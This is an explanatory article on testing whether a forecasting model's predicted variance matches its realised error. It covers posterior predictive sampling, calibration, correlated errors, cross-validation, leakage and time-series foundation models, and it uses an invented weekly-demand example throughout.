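# Checking a forecasting model's own error estimate against its realised error

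## What a model says about its own error

A point forecast gives a single figure, such as tomorrow's temperature, whereas a probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over possible outcomes and so implies how large its error is likely to be. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) notes that weather centres issue probabilistic forecasts, as does the Bank of England in its inflation report. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can compare the errors the forecast implied with the actual errors. Meteorologists treat this comparison as part of forecast verification, and machine-learning researchers as part of uncertainty calibration.

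The comparison matters to anyone who acts on the expected error as well as the forecast. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives the example of a sales manager who would like a single target figure for demand but still has to decide how much stock to make. Too much stock ties up money and too little loses sales, so the amount to hold in reserve depends on how wrong the forecast could be.

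### Predicted variance and realised error

A model's predictive distribution assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of one case. Its mean, m, is the point forecast. Its variance, v, is the probability-weighted average of the squared distance between the possible outcomes and m. This predicted variance is therefore the expected squared error of the point forecast under this distribution. The square root of v is the predicted standard deviation, which has the same units as the outcome.

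The realised error is the outcome minus the forecast, y − m. If demand turns out 3 units above the forecast, the squared error is 9. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors over a set of forecasts. Chatfield labels each error with its horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast was made, because errors tend to grow with the horizon. He also distinguishes forecast errors from residuals, the differences between a fitted model and the data used to fit it. Residuals are usually smaller because fitting adjusts the model to match those data.

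### Why the two should agree on average

Suppose that the outcome y comes from a process with true mean μ and true variance s². The squared error then splits into three parts:

(y − m)² = (y − μ)² + 2(y − μ)(μ − m) + (μ − m)²

Now average over the outcomes that the process could produce. The (y − μ)² term averages to s². The middle term averages to zero, because y falls above and below its own mean in equal measure. What remains is:

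expected squared error = s² + (μ − m)²

If the forecast is unbiased, m equals μ and the last term vanishes. If the predicted variance is also right, v equals s² and the expected squared error is v. Over many such forecasts, the MSE should therefore be close to the average predicted variance. This does not require the errors to be normally distributed. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, derives the same equality by treating each error as the predicted standard deviation multiplied by a random quantity that has mean 0 and variance 1 but can follow any distribution.

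The formula also shows how the equality can fail. The true variance may exceed the predicted variance, or the forecasts may be persistently too high or too low, which adds the squared bias to the MSE. Either fault makes the model look overconfident, because its errors are larger than the model predicted. Weather ensembles are sets of parallel forecasts whose spread indicates the expected error. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) warn in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that a biased ensemble can be mistaken for one with too little spread.

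A single forecast cannot test the equality, because v describes an average and one outcome gives only one squared error. Even when a normal predictive distribution is exactly right, the squared error falls below v in about 68% of cases and exceeds 3.8 times v in about 5%, so one small or large error does not prove that v was wrong. Leutbecher (2024), in *Ensemble Verification I*, a training course at the European weather centre ECMWF, illustrates this with a quiz question that asks whether a forecast giving a 10% chance of rain was good if it then rained. One day is not enough to tell. Dirkson and Buehner conclude that nobody can infer the true distribution from one outcome, so every practical check has to pool many forecasts. For the same reason, expected and realised error match only loosely from case to case, even in a perfect system. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather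 forecasts* (2020) notes that spread predicts only the average error, so spread and error never correlate perfectly.

Pooling forecasts can hide errors in the predicted variance, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Suppose a model predicts a variance of 6 for weeks in which the true variance is 2, and a variance of 2 for an equal number of weeks in which it is 6. The average predicted variance is 4, and so is the expected MSE if the forecasts are unbiased, but the predicted variance is wrong every week. The model has average calibration, meaning agreement between predicted variance and squared error over all forecasts together, but it lacks conditional calibration, which is the same agreement within groups of forecasts. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, define conditional calibration by predicted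 variance, so that among all forecasts with a predicted variance of v, the expected squared error should be v. Forecasts can also be grouped in other ways, such as by season or by horizon.

### Noise, uncertain parameters and a wrong model

A demand forecast can miss because of noise, which is variation in demand that the model's inputs do not explain. It can also miss because limited data leaves the model's parameters, such as the effect of a holiday, uncertain. Finally, the model may be misspecified, meaning that no parameter values make it match the process that produces the data.

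How much of the variation in outcomes counts as noise depends on the model's inputs. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting*, built artificial data in which a second variable shifted each outcome. The true noise variance averaged 3.09 for a model without access to that variable, and was 0.09 once the variable became an input. More training data without the variable could not have reduced the noise in this way, though it would have reduced the uncertainty about the parameters.

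Only part of this enters the predicted variance. *Learning to Predict Error for MRI Reconstruction* (2020) sets two formulas side by side, which in plain words are:

expected squared error = noise + variance of the fitted forecast + (systematic error)²

predicted variance = estimated noise + parameter uncertainty

The variance of the fitted forecast is how much forecasts differ from one training run to another, and the parameter uncertainty is the model's estimate of that variation. The predicted variance has no term for the systematic error, because the model estimates parameter uncertainty from how much its forecasts differ across plausible parameter values, often drawn from a posterior distribution. All those forecasts share one model form. If that form shifts them all in the same wrong direction, they still differ little from each other, and the estimated uncertainty stays small.

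Chen and Yu trained a neural network with an approximate posterior over its weights on 100 points from a wavy curve, and repeated this on five artificial datasets. The network missed the height of the curve's last peak, and the curves sampled from its posterior missed it by similar amounts. On average, the squared error of the network's predicted mean was 8.88, about 20 times its parameter uncertainty of 0.44.

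Yet the total predicted variance in that experiment was nearly right. Estimated noise and parameter uncertainty added up to 11.54, while true noise and the squared error of the mean added up to 11.97. The network's noise estimate was 11.10, against a true value of 3.09, because a model that learns its noise level from its own errors counts systematic errors as noise. A wrong model can therefore estimate its total error fairly well on inputs similar to its training data, while attributing that error to the wrong cause.

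The compensation depends on the new cases resembling the training data. Chen and Yu trained their networks on 1,000 points and then used them to forecast beyond the range of those points, where the true curve turned upwards but the fitted curves continued down. Intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained between 29.8% and 34.5%, depending on the method. The networks' parameter uncertainty rose outside the training range, but by far too little.

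Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that no method that expresses uncertainty as a distribution over models can detect the model's bias, since none has access to the truth from which the model deviates. They add that even a flexible model, such as a neural network that can represent the true curve, may miss it systematically because the data are finite and training procedures deliberately favour smoother or simpler fits. They advise assessing bias separately on held-out data, meaning outcomes used neither to fit nor to choose the model, and reading an estimate of parameter uncertainty as a lower bound.

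In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) starts from the observation that the assumed probability model almost never represents exactly how the data arose. This mismatch can account for most of a forecast's error. Chatfield reports an exercise in which the statistician David Draper compared ten economic models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models often disagreed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the overall predictive variance to uncertainty about the future within the selected model, which is normally the only part an analyst counts. Oil prices over a decade are an extreme case, and a weekly forecast with a long history should fare better.

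### Calibration, sharpness and accuracy

A model that passes a check of its predicted variance may still forecast badly. Accuracy is how small the realised errors are. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, which can be measured before the outcomes are known. Calibration is how well those distributions agree with the outcomes.

Gneiting and colleagues separated these properties with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. For each forecast, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ and forecast the correct distribution. Another, the "climatological" forecaster, ignored μ and always forecast the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both were calibrated, with 90% intervals that contained 90.0% of outcomes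 for the first forecaster and 90.7% for the second. Both also satisfy the variance equality, because their expected squared errors are 1 and 2, the same as the variances they forecast. But the climatological forecaster's intervals were wider, averaging 4.65 against 3.29. It also had a worse continuous ranked probability score, 0.78 against 0.56, on a scale that penalises the whole forecast distribution and where lower is better.

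The long-run distribution represents its own error correctly but doesn't help distinguish one week from another. A shop that already knows its average demand and the usual variation around it learns nothing from such a forecast. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes the difference between a climatological forecast and an ideal weather model entirely to the information behind them. A model may have the same weakness in its error estimate alone, if it forecasts each case well but assigns the same variance to all of them. Levi and colleagues point out that if this variance matches the overall MSE, their own calibration measure gives the model a perfect score, even though its error estimates don't distinguish safe forecasts from risky ones.

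Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated. Calibration comes first because anyone can make a forecast sharper by shrinking its variance, and only a comparison with outcomes can show that the result is overconfident.

### An example: weekly demand

An invented model forecasts weekly demand for a product. It has made forecasts for 100 held-out weeks, 50 of them calm and 50 busy, with holidays or promotions. Its predicted variance is 2 for every calm week and 6 for every busy week. All the figures below are also invented.

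| Weeks | Forecasts | Predicted variance | Realised MSE | MSE ÷ predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Busy | 50 | 6 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| All | 100 | 4 | 6.8 | 1.7 |

The model's estimated MSE was 4, but its realised MSE was 6.8. In units of demand, the typical error was about 2.6 rather than the estimated 2. Nearly all of the excess comes from the busy weeks. In the calm weeks, the difference between estimated and realised error is small enough that chance could easily explain it, and formal tests can make that judgement precise. The model correctly predicts larger errors in busy weeks than in calm ones, but it underestimates how much larger.

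The table does not show the cause, because either of two problems would raise the MSE. Busy weeks may be noisier than assumed in the model, or the model's estimate of the effect of promotions may be wrong, making its forecasts miss in the same direction each time.

Underestimating the variance makes the prediction intervals too narrow. If the errors in busy weeks are normal and centred on zero, with 1.9 times the predicted variance, their true standard deviation is √1.9, or about 1.38, times the predicted one. A 95% interval extends 1.96 predicted standard deviations either side of the forecast, which is only 1.96 ÷ 1.38 = 1.42 true standard deviations. The interval's coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it, is therefore about 84.5% instead of 95%, and misses rise from one week in 20 to roughly one in six.

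Only the upper end of the interval matters for the stock decision. A planner who stocks up to that level expects to run out in one week in 40. With these errors, the planner would run out in about one in 13. To keep the rate at one in 40, the planner would have to hold a reserve of 6.6 units above the forecast, rather than the 4.8 that the model's own variance implies.

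## Computing the expected error from posterior samples

The weekly demand example used predicted variances without showing how to calculate them. A Bayesian model calculates them from its posterior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible parameter values given the data. Few realistic models have a formula for this distribution, so software usually draws a few thousand sets of parameter values from it at random. Each set is a posterior sample, or draw. In one draw a promotion might add 3 units to weekly demand, and in another 5.

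### From draws to an expected error

For one future week, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take one draw of the parameters.
2. Simulate demand for that week from the model with those parameter values, including random noise.
3. Do the same for every other draw and average the simulated outcomes. This average is the forecast.
4. Average the squared distances between the simulated outcomes and the forecast. This is the expected squared error.

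The simulated outcomes are a sample from the model's predictive distribution, so step 4 estimates the predicted variance. According to Stan's *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a page in the manual of a widely used Bayesian statistics program, it is critical to draw the outcome at random in step 2. Demand would vary even if the parameters were known exactly, and the parameter draws alone don't include that variation.

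*A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) shows that the mean of the predictive distribution has the smallest expected squared error of any forecast. Any other forecast adds the square of its distance from the mean to this minimum, just as a bias does. If a shop publishes the median of a skewed distribution, or a planner rounds the forecast up for safety, the predicted variance alone is smaller than the expected squared error.

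### Noise and parameter uncertainty

The draws also show how much of the predicted variance comes from noise and how much from uncertain parameters. Suppose that draw j gives the week a mean of mⱼ and a noise variance of sⱼ², and that the forecast m is the average of all the mⱼ. An outcome simulated from draw j differs from m because of noise around mⱼ and because mⱼ itself differs from m. The noise averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes, as it did for the true process, and the expected squared distance under draw j is sⱼ² + (mⱼ − m)². Averaging over the draws gives:

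predicted variance = average of sⱼ² + average of (mⱼ − m)²

Statisticians know this as the law of total variance and write it, with θ for the parameters, as:

Var(y | data) = E[Var(y | θ, data)] + Var(E[y | θ, data])

More data affect the two parts differently. Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, work through a model with normal outcomes, a known noise variance σ² and an unknown mean. The prior distribution, which expresses what the model assumes about the mean before seeing any data, has variance τ². After n observations the predicted variance is:

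σ² + σ²τ² ÷ (σ² + nτ²)

With σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, the noise always contributes 4 to the expected squared error, while uncertainty about the mean contributes 1 before any data arrive, 0.25 after 12 weeks and 0.04 after 96 weeks.

The law can also divide the parameter uncertainty further, for example between the uncertain mean and an uncertain noise level. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that the size of these parts can depend on the order in which the analyst separates them, although the total stays the same. The share of the predicted variance attributed to one parameter can therefore depend on that order.

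### One busy week

Suppose the posterior for one busy week in the demand example consists of four equally likely draws. As before, the figures are invented.

| Draw | Mean demand | Noise variance | Squared distance of mean from 12 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Average | 12 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

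The forecast is 12, and the expected squared error is 3.5 + 2.5 = 6, which is the predicted variance for busy weeks in the earlier table. Draw 4 contributes half of it because its mean is far from the forecast.

A common shortcut loses part of this total. An analyst who averages the parameters and then treats the averages as certain gets a mean of 12 and a variance of only 2.5. In a linear model, as Stan's *Estimation error* shows, average parameter values produce the same forecast as averaging over all the draws, so checking the forecast won't reveal that the error estimate is wrong. If the errors were normal with variance 6, a 95% interval based on a variance of 2.5 would contain about 79% of outcomes.

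The other shortcut keeps all the draws but uses only their means, without simulating the noise. This gives 3.5, and the interval would contain about 87% of outcomes. The mistake is easy to make because software often has separate functions for draws of the mean and for simulated outcomes. In *Bayesian RMSE?*, a discussion on Stan's user forum, one user had calculated errors from draws of the mean, and another advised using simulated outcomes instead.

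The user's point forecasts had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of about 0.66, but the simulated outcomes differed from the real ones by a root mean square of about 0.96. The second figure is larger because, as Vehtari and Ojanen show, the expected squared distance between simulated and real outcomes is the forecast's squared error plus the predicted variance. Subtracting 0.66² from 0.96² leaves a predicted variance of roughly 0.49. Its square root, 0.70, is the model's expected error, which is close to the 0.66 observed. The expected error can be calculated directly from the distances between the simulated outcomes and the forecast, so the real outcomes are needed only for the comparison afterwards.

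The simpler answer at the end of the discussion was to read the expected RMSE from the model's noise parameter. That works for a regression with constant noise and enough data that parameter uncertainty adds little. In the busy week above, it would leave out more than half of the predicted variance.

### How many draws

In practice, the calculation uses a finite sample from the posterior, so its results include some sampling error. If the predictive distribution is roughly normal and the draws are independent, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of about √(2/M) for M draws. That is 14% for 100 draws and 2.2% for 4,000. Most software generates each draw by modifying the previous one, so neighbouring draws are similar, and 4,000 of them usually carry less information than 4,000 independent draws.

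An analyst can reduce the sampling error without taking more draws. When the model gives the mean for each draw directly, Stan's *Estimation error* recommends averaging those means instead of the noisy simulated outcomes, a technique called Rao-Blackwellization. In the busy week, this reduces the sampling variance of the forecast from 6/M to 3.5/M. Using the law of total variance, the analyst can reduce the sampling error in the expected error in the same way, by averaging the noise variances of the draws instead of simulating the noise.

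### Totals and averages over many weeks

The expected MSE over a set of weeks is the average of the predicted variances, which is 4 in the demand example. To express it in units of demand, the analyst should average the variances and then take the square root. Gallant and Wilson (2026) point out in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, a study of river flow forecasts, that averaging standard deviations understates the spread whenever the variances differ. In the demand example, it would give 1.93 instead of 2.

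A planner who orders stock for a whole season needs the error of the total, which also depends on how the weekly errors relate to each other. Vehtari and Ojanen explain that outcomes that are independent given the parameters become dependent when the parameters are uncertain. For example, if the true effect of a promotion is larger than the model's estimate, demand will tend to exceed the forecast in every promotion week.

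For two busy weeks, each with the four draws above and with independent noise, the mean totals in draws 1 to 4 are 20, 24, 22 and 30. They average 24 and have a variance of 14. The noise adds 2.5 for each week, so the expected squared error of the total is 19. Adding the two weekly variances would give only 12.

Over many weeks, even a weak correlation has a large effect. Suppose that 100 errors each have variance 4 and that every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the total is the sum of the 100 variances plus a covariance of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for each of the 100 × 99 ordered pairs:

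100 × 4 + 9,900 × 0.4 = 400 + 3,960 = 4,360

The variance of the total is 4,360, but it would be 400 if the errors were independent. The standard deviation is 66 units instead of 20, so a planner who assumed independence would hold less than a third of the reserve needed. For average weekly demand over the period, the variance is 4,360 ÷ 100² = 0.436 instead of 0.04. Adding more weeks with the same correlation could not bring it below 0.4, because the part of the error that the weeks share doesn't average out.

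The expected MSE is 4 whether or not the errors are correlated, but correlation changes how far the realised MSE is likely to be from 4. Simulating all 100 weeks together can show this effect.

Correlation can also reduce the error. *Neglecting correlations leads to misestimated model errors in EFT predictions* (2026) describes a case from physics in which a prediction adds an allowance for the model's inaccuracy to the model's output. Precise measurements tightly constrain the sum of the two, so if one is too high, the other tends to be too low. An analyst who treats them as independent can overestimate the prediction's error.

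Simulating all the weeks jointly preserves these relationships. The analyst takes one draw of the parameters, keeps it for the whole period and simulates each week in turn. If the model uses last week's demand as an input, each simulated week feeds into the next. Summing the weeks gives one simulated total, and the variance of these totals across the draws is the expected squared error of the forecast total.

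OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates*, part of an online forecasting textbook, demonstrates a version of this with Australian gas production. It simulates 10,000 six-month paths and adds up the months in each. The totals average 281.7, almost the same as the 281.8 from adding the monthly forecasts, and 95% of them lie between 254.1 and 311.4. All the paths use the same fitted parameters, so this interval omits parameter uncertainty. Drawing new parameters from the posterior for each path would include it.

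Separate predictive distributions for each week are not enough to calculate the error of a total. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) uses a coin to illustrate this. One forecaster believes each toss independently has a one in three chance of tails. Another believes the coin always lands the same way, with a one in three chance that it is always tails. They give identical forecasts for any single toss, but for five tails in a row the first gives a probability of 1 in 243 and the second gives 1 in 3.

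In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) surveyed time-series foundation models, which are large models trained to forecast many kinds of series without refitting. They found that two-thirds produce only point forecasts or a separate distribution for each time step. A planner using one of these models has to add an assumption about how the steps are related.

*Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one, to generate correlated sample paths. This is orders of magnitude faster than simulating one step at a time. The model in *PathFM* (2026) learns to generate entire future paths, so it doesn't need a copula. With either method, the accuracy of the error estimate for a total depends on the correlations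 between weeks, which checking individual weeks does not test.

### Forecasts that average a few members

With thousands of draws, the forecast is practically equal to the mean of the predictive distribution. Weather centres often have only a few dozen ensemble members, because each one requires a run of the forecasting model that takes a lot of computation. The average of so few members has sampling error, which adds to the forecast's error.

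Suppose that the n members and the true outcome all vary independently around a common centre with variance σ². The error of the ensemble mean is the outcome's deviation from that centre minus the average of the members' deviations. Its variance is:

σ² + σ²/n = σ² × (n + 1)/n

If the planner averaged only ten simulated outcomes for the busy week, the expected squared error would be 6.6 instead of 6. With 50 outcomes it would be 6.12, and with 4,000 the difference would be negligible.

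The formula needs an unbiased estimate of σ², which the analyst gets by dividing the sum of the members' squared deviations by n − 1. Dividing by n makes the estimate too small, so the factor must then be (n + 1)/(n − 1), or 1.22 for ten members. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) gives similar corrections and explains that they are needed because the mean of a finite ensemble differs from the population mean. For the same reason, *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, multiplies the spread-skill ratio by the square root of (n + 1)/n. This ratio is the typical predicted standard deviation divided by the RMSE, and with the correction it is about 1 for a perfect ensemble of any size.

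The derivation treats the truth as another ensemble member. Independence is stricter than necessary, since the result also holds if the members and the truth are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the truth with any member leaves their joint distribution unchanged. According to Dirkson and Buehner, this requires that, over many forecasts, the members have the same mean and variance as the truth, and that a member's covariance with the truth equal its covariance with another member.

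The factor corrects only for ensemble size, so it cannot fix an ensemble that breaks these conditions. Gallant and Wilson trained ten neural networks to predict daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. The networks differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. After the correction, the standard deviation of the errors was still 2.1 to 4.4 times the ensemble spread, depending on the predicted flow.

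Part of that gap comes from the method. Each network predicts a single value, so the spread between the networks' predictions omits the noise in the outcomes, as did the shortcut that gave 3.5 in the busy week. Errors in the flow measurements also add to the apparent forecast error. Gallant and Wilson therefore advise caution about the absolute size of the ratio and put more weight on its growth at higher flows.

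Errors common to all ten networks are also missing from the spread, because they cancel when one network's prediction is subtracted from another's.

### An expectation under the model

The expected squared error computed from posterior draws also assumes that the model is right, because the model both makes the forecast and simulates the outcomes used to score it. More draws make the estimate more precise but can't reveal that the model is wrong. With a million draws, the predicted variance for a busy week in the example would be very close to 6, but the realised MSE in those weeks would still be 11.4.

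The precision of the computed expected error depends on draws that represent the posterior accurately, and some approximate methods produce a posterior that is too narrow. Analysts can check the sampling software on simulated data, but if the model is wrong, the expected error will be wrong even when the draws represent the model's posterior accurately.

Vehtari and Ojanen use the term "self predictive" for methods that assess a model by its own predictive distribution, and warn that these have no built-in protection against poor fit. If someone used such a method to choose between models, a model that predicted every outcome with zero variance would win because its expected error would be zero. Only comparing its predictions with real outcomes could show that this estimate was wrong.

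When the analyst averages over several models, the predicted variance also includes the disagreement between their forecasts, with each forecast weighted by its model's posterior probability. This would help if one model assumed a fixed promotion effect and another let it vary by season. But the calculation covers only the models the analyst listed, and it will miss any error they all share.

### Cross-validation

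Cross-validation instead estimates the error from real outcomes. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, forecasts the missing outcome and squares the error. The analyst repeats this for every observation and averages the squared errors to estimate the MSE. If the model omits something that makes demand jump in busy weeks, the errors for those weeks will be large and the estimate will rise.

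Removing the observation matters because a model's errors on the data used to fit it are usually too small. Vehtari and Ojanen note that this problem is worst for flexible models.

Refitting a slow model hundreds of times may be impractical. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) provides a way to reuse the existing posterior draws instead. To approximate a fit without a given observation, the method weights each draw by 1 divided by the observation's probability density under that draw. Draws that fit the observation well get less weight, because including the observation had made them more likely.

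The four draws of the busy week show the effect. Suppose the model had been fitted to data that included this week, with an invented demand of 13 and normal noise. The ordinary forecast of 12 has a squared error of 1. Reweighting gives 59% of the weight to draw 1, which fitted worst, so the forecast falls to about 11.1 and the squared error rises to about 3.6. Even in a large sample, a few draws can carry most of the weight and make the result unstable, so the method smooths the largest weights.

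*Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) recommends cross-validation when the analyst doesn't trust the model to be well specified. It gives the example of a model that predicts the strength of concrete three months after casting. Cross-validation gave engineers a limit on the error that was expected to hold for 90% of new castings, so they could judge whether the predictions were accurate enough to use.

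An error estimate based on real outcomes is more variable than one based on posterior draws, because there are usually far fewer outcomes than draws. If errors in busy weeks were independent and normal with variance 6, an MSE from 50 such weeks would have a standard error of 1.2, compared with about 0.13 for an estimate from 4,000 independent draws. Cross-validation also estimates an average over past cases, whereas posterior draws give a separate expected error for each future week. A planner who wants a larger reserve in busy weeks than in calm ones needs these separate estimates, as well as real outcomes to check them against.

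## Choosing held-out data that give a fair test

Comparing a model's estimated error with its realised error is a fair test only if the model was built without the outcomes used in the test. Otherwise, the realised errors will usually be too small, and an overconfident model may appear to estimate its error correctly.

### Fitted data and new data

For example, suppose that measurements of a quantity vary around an unknown mean, *a*, with normal noise of variance 1. The analyst has one measurement, *y*, and a flat prior, which gives every value of *a* equal weight. The posterior for *a* is normal with mean *y* and variance 1, and the forecast for the next measurement is *y*.

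The residual is y − y = 0 however noisy the measurement was, so the forecast looks perfect. A new measurement will differ from the forecast because it has its own noise, with variance 1, and because the forecast differs from a by the noise in the first measurement, also with variance 1. These two deviations are independent, so the expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. The full posterior correctly predicts this variance of 2 if the model is right, with 1 from noise and 1 from uncertainty about a.

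When the forecast is the average of n measurements, the squared residuals average 1 − 1/n, in units of the noise variance. The expected squared error on a new measurement is 1 + 1/n, which equals the predicted variance. For ten measurements, these values are 0.9 and 1.1. The gap shrinks with more data and grows with more fitted parameters. An analyst who compared predicted variances with residuals would conclude that this correct model overestimates its errors, and might approve a model that underestimates them.

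Choosing a model with the same data used to fit it widens the gap between its error on those data and its error on new data. Chatfield calls this the "optimism principle", meaning that the best-fitting of several models appears to fit better than it really does. He cites neural networks fitted to a series of airline data. The standard deviation of their one-step-ahead errors was typically about twice as large on test data as on training data, and the ratio was larger for the more complicated networks.

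Formulas such as the Akaike information criterion correct the error on fitted data for this optimism without needing new outcomes. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) reviewed several of these formulas in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* and concluded that no method is at once accurate, nearly unbiased and quick to compute for models in general.

### Matching the test to the forecasts

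A good test imitates the way people will use the forecasts. The main designs differ in what they hold out:

| Design | Held-out data | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random share of the cases | Cases are independent and plentiful |
| Leave-one-out | Each case in turn | Cases are independent and scarce |
| Leave-one-group-out | Each shop, patient or site in turn | Forecasts will cover new groups |
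| Rolling origin | The period after a date that moves forward | Forecasts will cover the future |

In every design, the predicted variance must come from the same fit as the forecast. A variance from a model fitted to all the data would already reflect the outcome under test.

Predicting a new case in a familiar group is easier than predicting one in a new group. Suppose average demand differs between shops with a variance of 3, and weekly noise within each shop has a variance of 4. The expected squared error is about 4 for a shop with a long sales history, but about 7 for a shop that has just opened, because its average is not yet known. A random split of all the weekly records puts every shop in the fitting data, so it tests only the error for shops with a sales history. Gelman and colleagues make the same distinction for posterior samples, where each draw for a new group must include a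 newly simulated group effect.

A similar problem arises with time series, because leave-one-out keeps the weeks on both sides of the missing one, while a real forecast can use only past weeks. Suppose each week's deviation from average demand is 0.8 times the previous week's deviation plus a random shock with variance 1. A model that makes the best use of both neighbouring weeks has an expected squared error of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8²) = 0.61. The best forecast from past weeks has an expected squared error of 1 for next week and 2.31 for four weeks ahead. The model might correctly estimate its error for the missing week, but this check doesn't test its error estimates for the forecasts the planner relies on.

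Gelman and colleagues note that ordinary cross-validation can work for some time series, such as a stable process in which each value depends only on the one before. For other series with short-range dependence, they mention h-block cross-validation, which leaves out the test case and the h observations on each side of it.

A rolling origin avoids the problem by never using later data. The analyst fits the model to data up to some date, forecasts the following weeks, moves the date forward and repeats. Chatfield reports that Williams and Goodman proposed an early version in 1971. They split a series in two, fitted a model to the first part and forecast the second, then moved one observation from the second part to the first and refitted. For monthly numbers of business telephone lines, the errors resembled a skewed gamma distribution more than a normal one. They therefore took their prediction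 intervals directly from the distribution of past errors, with promising results. Chatfield presumes that few others used the method because it required too much computation for the early 1970s.

Refitting a large model still takes a lot of compute. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) that the analyst can instead keep the fitted model fixed and move only the forecast date. This is a fair test if the planner won't refit every week either.

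The held-out weeks should also contain the same mix of conditions as the weeks to come. Half of the 100 weeks in the demand example are busy. In a year with 10 busy weeks out of 52, the same errors within each type of week would give an MSE of about 4.0 against a predicted variance of 2.8. The same model would then have a ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.7.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a test forecast uses information that nobody had on the forecast date. Revised data are a common source. Statistical offices correct economic figures for months or years after first publishing them, and shops adjust their sales for returns. If the test uses today's corrected figures as inputs, the model gets better data than it would have had at the time. A fair test uses the figures as they stood on the forecast date.

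If a model uses future values of an input, such as the coming week's temperature, the test should supply the forecast issued beforehand instead of the value measured later. Chatfield lists the need to forecast such inputs among the reasons prediction intervals are too narrow in practice.

Tuning on the test set leaks information through the analyst's choices. Suppose an analyst tries 20 equally good versions of a model on 100 held-out weeks and keeps the one with the lowest MSE. With normal errors, each MSE has a relative standard error of about 14%. If the 20 results were independent, the lowest would on average be about 26% below the true value. Versions tested on the same weeks make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it always makes the chosen version look more accurate than it is. The analyst can avoid this by tuning on one set of weeks and testing once on a later set.

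The error estimate must also be tested on data that were not used to adjust it. In the demand example, multiplying every predicted variance by 1.7 would make their average match the MSE exactly, but the same 100 weeks could not then show whether the correction works on new ones.

Near-duplicates are harder to spot because one series can reappear under another name, on another scale or cut into different windows, as Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *TSFMAudit*. For example, the public dataset Elecdemand is part of another, Australian Electricity Demand, with every value divided by 1,000. Meyer and colleagues advise comparing the data instead of relying on names. They also argue that hourly and daily versions of one series should count as dependent, so a model trained on one should not be tested on the other.

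### Pretrained forecasting models

Leakage is more likely with time-series foundation models because their developers train them on large collections of public data. Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets used for 22 such models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models.

Leaving the test series out of the training data may not be enough. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro with models trained only on other transport, such as buses and trains. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training data ended before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when the data ran through it. The later data reflected events that affected all transport in the city, including the metro.

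If leakage reduced every error in the demand example by 43% and left the predicted variances unchanged, the MSE would fall from 6.8 to about 2.2. An overconfident model with a predicted variance of 4 would then appear too cautious.

Madrid was an extreme case, because nearly all the training series were closely related to the target. Meyer and colleagues therefore ran a test with a smaller share of related series, using the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small model on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices, and forecast the S&P 500, which was not among them. Extending the seven indices through 2020 lowered the mean absolute error up to 1 May from about 217 to 190, but made almost no difference after that date. The size of the effect in the big commercial and open models remains largely unknown.

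A model can forecast a smooth seasonal series accurately without having trained on it, so a suspiciously small error does not prove leakage. To test for leakage, Li and colleagues fine-tune the model briefly on the suspect dataset. If the error drops quickly while the model's parameters barely change, the model may already have learned that dataset. Easy data also speed up learning, so they compare the result with reference models that did not train on the dataset. Their method detected known overlaps better than ten alternatives, but they set its threshold to avoid false positives, so it can miss some cases.

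A more direct solution is to test on outcomes from after the model's release. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this for six pretrained models and seven simpler methods, using data from January 2026 onwards. Pretrained models clearly won in five of seven groups of series. Their largest advantage over the best classical method, a 28% lower scaled error, was on weekly Wikipedia page views. The best model there was from the TimesFM family, whose developers say Wikipedia page views made up most of their original training data.

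The model could not have memorised page views from 2026, but it could have learned how page views usually behave. Those patterns would also help it forecast Wikipedia traffic in real use. Good results on page views give little assurance about its forecasts of spare-parts demand, however, so a parts planner should test the model on series like their own.

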